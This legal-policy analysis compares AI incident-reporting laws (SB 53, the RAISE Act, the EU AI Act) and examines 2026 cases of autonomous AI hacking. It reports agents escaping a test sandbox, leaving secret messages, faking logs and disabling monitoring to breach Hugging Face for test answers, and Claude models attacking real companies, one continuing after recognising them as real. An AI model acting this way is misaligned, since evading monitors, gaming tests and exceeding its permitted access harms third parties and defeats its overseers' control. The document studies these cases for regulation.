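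Supporters, including the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that these were the risks governments most needed evidence about. The companies had warned about these risks, but nothing required them to report a serious incident. Anthropic backed the final version because it would make existing voluntary practices mandatory, so that competitors could not gain an advantage by disclosing less.

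The working group had pointed out that reporting systems in other industries also collect near misses, which weighs against limiting reports to actual harm. Such a limit makes the duty easier to apply, since a company can usually establish whether somebody was injured, while engineers may reasonably disagree about whether the risk has grown. But the law keeps incident reports out of public records, and a developer can amend a report later, so a false alarm would do little damage. The difficulty of judging risk therefore seems too weak a reason to leave out the theft of a model's weights.

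The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Catastrophic risk and the reporting duty in SB 53

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

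- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Cybercrime law requires a human offender, but this clause on cyberattacks applies only when no human was meaningfully in charge. If a criminal directed a frontier model step by step in an attack on a power grid and 200 people died, the deaths would probably not fall under the clause. The July version would have covered this attack because it included models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

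The comparison with human crimes is also a problem because murder and theft each require a state of mind, and the law does not specify what state of mind to imagine when a machine does the act. A lawyer could imagine a person who acted deliberately, which would make the clause broad, or one who knew only what was in the model's records. The clause on cyberattacks avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether a human would have committed a crime, but the law doesn't define "cyberattack."

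In July the bill counted only harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which matters for software that runs in many copies. If 10,000 copies of an agent each stole $200,000 from a different company, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 10,000 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has settled whether AI incident reporting in general should count the same failure in many places as one incident or many.

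A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee proposed the 24-hour rule in July, when the theft of a model's weights would have been reportable even if no one was hurt. Under the final definition, the theft becomes an incident only after someone is hurt. If a terrorist group steals a model and no one has yet been hurt, this law therefore doesn't require the developer to warn anyone within 24 hours, however dangerous the model, unless another part of the definition applies.

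Deception is the main event that a developer must report before any harm occurs. The exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so it doesn't apply if a model secretly disables the monitoring while the developer is measuring how well it writes code. The developer itself must still decide whether the episode shows a materially increased risk of a catastrophe.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the developers' reports. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary every year.

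### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its definition of a safety incident closely followed the one in the vetoed SB 1047. It covered any known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered autonomous model behaviour that no user requested, the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

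California enacted its law first. When Newsom signed it, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, replaces New York's definition with California's definition of a critical safety incident. It keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline and sends reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

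New York's deadline is therefore shorter than California's, but its incident category is much narrower than the one its legislature first passed. A company that operates in both states has only one definition to learn, which was a large part of the argument for copying California's. However, the two states' definitions now have the same gaps.

### The definitions compared

| Text | Harm done or risk shown | Human or machine actor | Tests included | Size of harm | Deadline | Who is told |
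|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Harm done | Either | Yes, as part of development | No minimum | None | Reporting is voluntary |
| OECD hazard | Plausible future harm | Either | Yes, as part of development | No minimum | None | Reporting is voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Harm done | Either | Mostly not, before a product's release | Mostly "serious" | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities |
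| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Harm done or a serious cybersecurity breach | Either | Yes under the code, but the Act exempts research | Mostly "serious" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Risk shown | Either | Yes | Risk of mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| SB 53 | Harm done, or risk shown by deception | Either for weights, otherwise mainly a machine | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Any death or injury, or a catastrophe (over 50 people or $1 billion) | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
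| RAISE Act as passed | Harm done or risk shown | Either | Yes | 100 people or $1 billion, or a greater risk of this | 72 hours | Attorney General and homeland security division |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

A hypothetical case shows how much the differences matter. A developer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in their company's software. Without being told to, the agent uses a leaked password to enter a supplier's network and deletes records that cost $3 million to restore. Nobody is hurt, and the agent hides nothing.

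The break-in is an AI incident under the OECD's definition because it harmed property. Under the EU code it is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. If the developer has not signed the code, its duty to report depends on whether $3 million is "serious harm to property". SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required a report within 72 hours if the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The July version of SB 53 would probably also have required a report, because the developer lost control of a model and property was harmed. Under SB 53 as signed and New York's amended RAISE Act, the developer has nothing to report, because the case involves no injury, no deception and far less than $1 billion in damage.

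### What counts as loss of control

The invented case assumes that the developer lost control of the agent, but it would not count as loss of control under some definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of the term in writing about AI, and definitions from other industries were little help. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal information.

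The EU code defines loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts from 30 countries wrote for governments, used a much narrower definition in 2025. It required one or more general-purpose AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

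Stix and colleagues tested both definitions on real behaviour. In one case, a coding system already in use wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. This could count as loss of control under the code, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report, because regaining control was easy. Loss of control was already happening in 2025 by the code's definition but had yet to occur by the Safety Report's.

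The Safety Report's 2026 edition changed the wording to say that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*). Cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly now clearly count, which the earlier version left in doubt. Gruetzemacher favours the narrow definition because he is planning for catastrophes, which need measures as drastic as shutting down power grids. He also includes accidental loss of control, in which no AI system is working against people, such as when many agents interact faster than anyone can supervise them.

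A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond the scope its designers intended or changes its own safety limits without permission. Taken literally, this covers the deleted database and many ordinary software faults. The bill would use the term to decide which risks the Department of Energy should evaluate, and a broad definition does less damage there than in a law that requires a report for every event.

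Writing about AI loss of control had concentrated on very large disasters. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic cost. The least costly came to about $30 billion, and four ended in human extinction. Their method may have favoured large events, because small accidents seldom get a detailed scenario. They proposed separating deviations, which do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. They put the upper limit for deviations at about $1.4 billion, based on a U.S. government threshold for national emergencies.

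SB 53 makes loss of control reportable without defining it. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant ignores an order to stop, two workers suffer burns, and an engineer cuts off its power a minute later. Under the EU code's definition, the developer lost control and would have to report the injuries to California. Under the Safety Report's definition, the developer did not lose control, because the engineer regained it quickly and easily. The developer has to choose between these definitions before the state knows about the incident, and the narrower one would not require a report.

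## The first cases of autonomous hacking, 2026

In July 2026 the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to attack those targets. The break-ins injured no one, and the known losses were far below the $1 billion at which damage counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Officials in the United States and Europe then had to decide whether laws written for human intruders or for disasters covered the break-ins.

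### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure the most they could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for installing software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test.

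According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started weeks earlier, in May, when agents in training began using the software service to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Late that month, one internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet use. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team fixed the weakness it knew of and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

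Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, reported by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents took credentials and gained control of servers, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to hold test material. None of this improved their scores. Most agents already had the right answer and kept going because they wrongly believed that the marking also checked how they had found it.

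Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion through an internal security alert on 19 July, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day, but California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed.

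### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest took place in April, before the attack on Hugging Face. In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor had left a connection open.

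The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that the internet was simulated. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

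Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models followed their instructions while holding a false belief. That description fits Mythos 5 and the research model better than it fits Opus 4.7, which no longer held that belief.

### Who intended the access

The CFAA's access offence requires intention, so a prosecutor would first have to say whose intention it was. One possible answer is the model's. Some of OpenAI's AI agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", which would be damaging evidence if a human employee had written it. Seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they*, attributes this argument to the legal news site Above the Law and rejects it because it would amount to granting the agent personhood.

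The Ninth Circuit supported the rejection on 4 August in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about an AI assistant that shops on Amazon at a customer's request through the customer's own browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court held that "whoever" in the CFAA means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The court found that the customer, not the assistant's maker, Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and it lifted an order that had barred the assistant from the site.

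This ruling both hurts and helps OpenAI. Perplexity won because its servers never contacted Amazon's, but OpenAI built the agents, ran them on its own infrastructure and was their only user. If agents are tools, these seem to have been OpenAI's. But even if the break-in counts as OpenAI's access, that does not make the access intentional. The judges also said they were not establishing a legal regime for agentic AI, and their case did not involve an agent acting without a user's direction.

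The remaining candidates are OpenAI's staff. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out. OpenAI says no human directed the attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which he called another experiment that escaped the lab. The main difference is that Robert Morris deliberately released his worm to get into strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI had built a barrier to keep its agents away from them.

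A prosecutor's best argument for a charge is probably that OpenAI did want its agents to break into systems, and that Morris never chose his individual targets either. The argument fits Anthropic even better, because its instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. But the offence requires intending both the hacking and the lack of authorisation. Both companies intended only the hacking, because they meant the agents to attack test systems they had permission to attack.

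Schneier also thought that the result would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, made a similar comparison in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He expected an eventual indictment or sanctions if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately. The harm to Hugging Face would be the same in his example, so the legal treatment would differ because of intent.

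### Wilful blindness and recklessness

Because intention is hard to prove, lawyers have looked for a weaker standard that might suffice. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes a user who tells an agent to hack, a user whose vague instructions foreseeably lead to hacking, and an agent that does something nobody anticipated. The law firm expects prosecution to be easy in the first case and very difficult in the third. For vague instructions, it suggests the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

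OpenAI had warnings, but by its account, one team saw forbidden internet use in late May and different people led the response in July without understanding what that use meant. That looks like bad communication, not the deliberate avoidance that wilful blindness requires. Internal emails could show something worse. Even then, wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, and the CFAA's access offence requires intention, which is a stricter standard.

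*AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), argues that a company might commit the CFAA's reckless damage offence by running a highly capable model, with its safeguards off and its task to exploit software, in an environment with some connection to the internet. Doing so is plausibly reckless, but recklessness in that offence applies to the damage, and the intruder must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Someone who was only reckless about whether a break-in would happen falls outside it.

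In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a civil claim over a remote update that had unintentionally damaged a car's systems. Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars, so the case doesn't show that unintended access is enough. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under the CFAA without waiting for a prosecutor, but it would still have to prove a violation of the statute, which raises the same problem of intent.

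Other crimes do punish recklessness about the whole event. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes *People v. Knoller*, in which a California jury convicted a woman of crimes including involuntary manslaughter after she ignored repeated warnings about dogs that killed a neighbour. Companies have been harder to convict. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fuel-tank fire, and after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver, not the company. If an agent broke into a hospital and a patient died, prosecutors could at least consider a homicide charge based on recklessness. If nobody died, there would be no reckless version of the hacking offence for them to charge.

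British law would probably give the same result. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no intent to secure unauthorised access, which section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires, and identifies a possible gap in liability for people who recklessly or negligently release a system that causes harm. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised.

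### Executive Order 14409

A few weeks before the attack, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 4 of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". This expressly includes using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

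The order is written for a person who uses an AI tool with a criminal aim. The section is headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", and according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the order creates no new offences. To show that someone acted "illegally", a prosecutor must therefore still rely on the CFAA, which requires intention. Cohen and colleagues believe that the order increases the risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards, and it might encourage a prosecutor to try a doubtful theory. But press coverage of the cases against OpenAI in November and December mentions no criminal charge.

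The episode is evidence on whether legal categories or priorities decide what prosecutors pursue. Unusually, the priority had already been set in writing, the FBI knew about the attack, and OpenAI had publicly admitted that its models were responsible. As far as the public record shows, prosecutors still had no offence that fitted. But they may also have been reluctant to charge an important American company, so the evidence is weaker than if they had tried and failed, as they did in the Prestel case.

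### Testing the attack against SB 53

The incident categories written between 2023 and 2025 looked more promising because they do not require a guilty person. The broadest one applied easily. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records that a malfunction of AI systems directly caused the unauthorised access. These entries are AI-generated, do not represent the OECD's official view, and place no duty on anyone.

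California's law does impose a duty to report, but at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached the same conclusion more tentatively in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and noted that New York's and Illinois's laws use an identical definition.

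Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the law require actual harm, and none of them applies:

- **Theft or alteration of a model's weights** counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents did gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July, but even if they had copied a model, nobody was hurt.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** fits the conduct closely, because a frontier model carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but the harm was nowhere near large enough.
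- **Loss of control** also requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents under most definitions of the phrase, but the injury is missing.

The remaining kind, deception, is much closer. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

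In the wording that Arnold and Llerena quote, that last condition applies only to the deception category, so an agent that injured somebody during a test would still cause a reportable incident. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit deception, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to OpenAI at all. Some press coverage instead treated the condition as a general exemption for tests. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

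In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report, published on 26 August, supplied some of the missing evidence. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left one another secret messages. Snow gave his opinion on 10 August, before the report was published.

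The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They reasoned that most improvements in AI increase what an agent could do, and that an attack with limited losses is far from mass casualties. There is a good argument that the condition was met, because the law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack showed both. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls. Having written this in August, OpenAI can't easily maintain that the attack demonstrated no increase in risk.

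A second episode fits the deception category even better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If no test prompted this, the only serious question left would be whether risk had increased. Because the law keeps incident reports out of public records, OpenAI may have filed one about either episode without the public knowing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

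Anthropic has an easier case under SB 53. Its models hurt nobody and did not deceive Anthropic, which had unintentionally given them false information.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He is probably right, because that bill covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and it did not require deception. But it did require a demonstrably increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. The July 2025 version of SB 53 is a clearer comparison, because it made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property, and Hugging Face had to repair compromised systems. The September 2025 amendments are therefore the most likely reason that OpenAI had no clear duty to report.

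The attack became public despite the missing duty to report it. Hugging Face published its findings. OpenAI published two accounts and let outsiders investigate, but it decided what they could examine. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the first warning signs dated from May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

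A mandatory report might not have revealed much more, because the existing laws require little beyond a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want states to be able to demand details, such as when the developer first noticed a problem. They also object to a threshold that depends on deception or increased risk, since an official often cannot judge either until after receiving the report.

### The EU's research exemption

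The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the serious incidents to be reported, even when no one is injured. But Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, and both companies' agents broke out during tests.

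The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the exemption seems strongest in that case. It is weaker for any model already on the market when its developer ran the test. Regulators could also cite Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

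The Commission appears to favour another argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company's wrong would be how it managed its risks, and the test would be evidence of that. Some lawyers doubt this argument, and theirs is the plainer reading of the Act. If they are right, the Act would not cover a developer's most capable models at the stage when the developer runs them with the fewest safeguards.

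The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after both companies had disclosed the break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In October speeches, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

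The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales.

### *California v. OpenAI*

While these questions remained open, California used older and broader laws. On 16 November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conditions that harm or endanger a community or a large number of people. Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

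The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and constant monitoring while ignoring its own policies. The state doesn't have to dispute OpenAI's statement that no human directed the attack, because its case is about how people at OpenAI chose the test conditions beforehand and described them to the public.

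The complaint also cites other incidents, including attacks on websites and on foreign governments' health databases. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state accuses the company of refusing to give details.

OpenAI's own August report contains some of the best evidence for both sides. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that early signals should have triggered a faster response, and found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. A court could find that some kind of escape was foreseeable without finding that this one was.

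OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI listed its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. The comparison with other companies may not help OpenAI much in court, because the risk is easier to foresee if every laboratory has seen its agents misbehave.

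The state wants the return of money and profits, up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and orders that would change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted each of the 80 admitted losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be up to $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each customer it found the company had misled. The orders probably matter more than the penalties, because they could set rules for testing that no legislature has written.

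In California's suit, as in the British forgery charge in the Prestel case, officials used existing law because no specific law fitted. The forgery charge failed because forgery was narrowly defined. Unfair competition and public nuisance are broadly defined, so California is less likely to lose on definitions and more likely to face arguments about how far such vague laws should extend.

### Other inquiries and negligence

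Several other officials opened inquiries. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC's main statute prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Hugging Face is a business and its customers lost little, so a claim of deception about safeguards seems more promising than one of unfairness, and the same may be true in California.

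Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general began investigating OpenAI in August, after a group of states had written a joint letter. Senator Josh Hawley demanded internal communications by 1 October. OpenAI told CyberScoop that the incident was an important moment for AI safety and that it had investigated and published its findings.

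Organisations that suffer a break-in can also sue for negligence. As Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains, they would need to show that the developer failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm. The first company whose agent escapes has the best chance of arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, but that argument weakens with each new case. Under a recent California law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot avoid civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

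The largest disagreement, described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is over whether companies should be strictly liable for whatever their agents do or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI's earlier testing of the sandbox would be central to its defence under a negligence standard but irrelevant under strict liability. Courts may also have to divide the blame. Anthropic and its contractor both missed the open internet connection, and in Australia a user's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class.

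Hugging Face may never test any of this in court. Its chief executive has no plans to sue, and the company has since worked with OpenAI on its investigation. The organisations whose systems Claude entered have more reason to complain, because two of them learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic contacted them.

### Results by December 2026

| Category | Result | Element that decided it | Status in early December 2026 |
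|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA access and damage offences | No known charge | A person must have intended the unauthorised access | No prosecution reported |
| Executive Order 14409 | Adds nothing without an underlying offence | The access must already be illegal | In force |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Probably no offence | A person must know that the access is unauthorised | No case reported |
| SB 53: weights, catastrophe and loss of control | Not reportable | No injury, and damage far below $1 billion | State's view unchanged as far as is known |
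| SB 53: deception | Not reportable according to the state in August, but arguable on later evidence | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Any report would be confidential |
| EU AI Act | Undecided | Whether the research exemption covers internal tests | Commission assessing replies; formal cases possible in December or January |
| California unfair competition and public nuisance law | Suit against OpenAI | Foreseeable danger and misleading statements about safety | Pending since 16 November |
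| Federal consumer protection law | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Unfair or deceptive practices | No case announced |
| Negligence | No suit by Hugging Face | Foreseeable harm and a lack of reasonable precautions | Available to other victims |

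## Drafting international categories that include autonomous misbehaviour

No worldwide treaty covers an AI system that breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to. But by the end of 2026, many governments had asked for arrangements that would need a name for such an event. On 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability.

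The nine governments and nine companies that signed the Paris Call on 9 November went a little further. According to the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signals of serious harm. They did not define an AI control incident, and they promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

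Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A year is very short for a treaty. The Budapest Convention took more than four years from the first committee to signing, and the UN convention took five from the vote that started it to its adoption. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. Washington seems to prefer a different approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that President Trump and a number of AI executives concluded an agreement in September that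 relies mainly on self-regulation.

California will probably adopt new wording first. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would limit these incidents to "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That wording would not cover an agent that deleted a supplier's records without exposing them. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills at a hearing on 27 October. Anthropic had told the governor in a letter that month that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose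 severe risks. *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026) describes a package introduced on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requirements for emergency shutdown plans.

Other governments may follow California's decisions. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ziosi et al. (2026) point out that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and they think California must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

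### Existing law, with the model as a tool

The simplest course is to write no new category. If an AI agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, then whoever runs it is responsible for what it does, and lawyers already know how to argue about people who misuse dangerous tools. About four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI under two laws that don't mention AI. Such general duties don't go out of date when the technology changes, and they keep attention on the company. New Zealand's argument in the UN talks, that a new technology does not by itself justify new obligations, is strongest here.

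This approach depends on somebody discovering the misbehaviour. California could sue because Hugging Face and OpenAI had voluntarily published accounts of the attack. The approach also works badly across borders. The cybercrime treaties help states gather evidence for criminal cases, but California's case is civil. If OpenAI had been based in another country, the state's Attorney General could not have used those treaties to obtain its logs, and the other country might have had no law like California's.

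### Harms, whoever or whatever causes them

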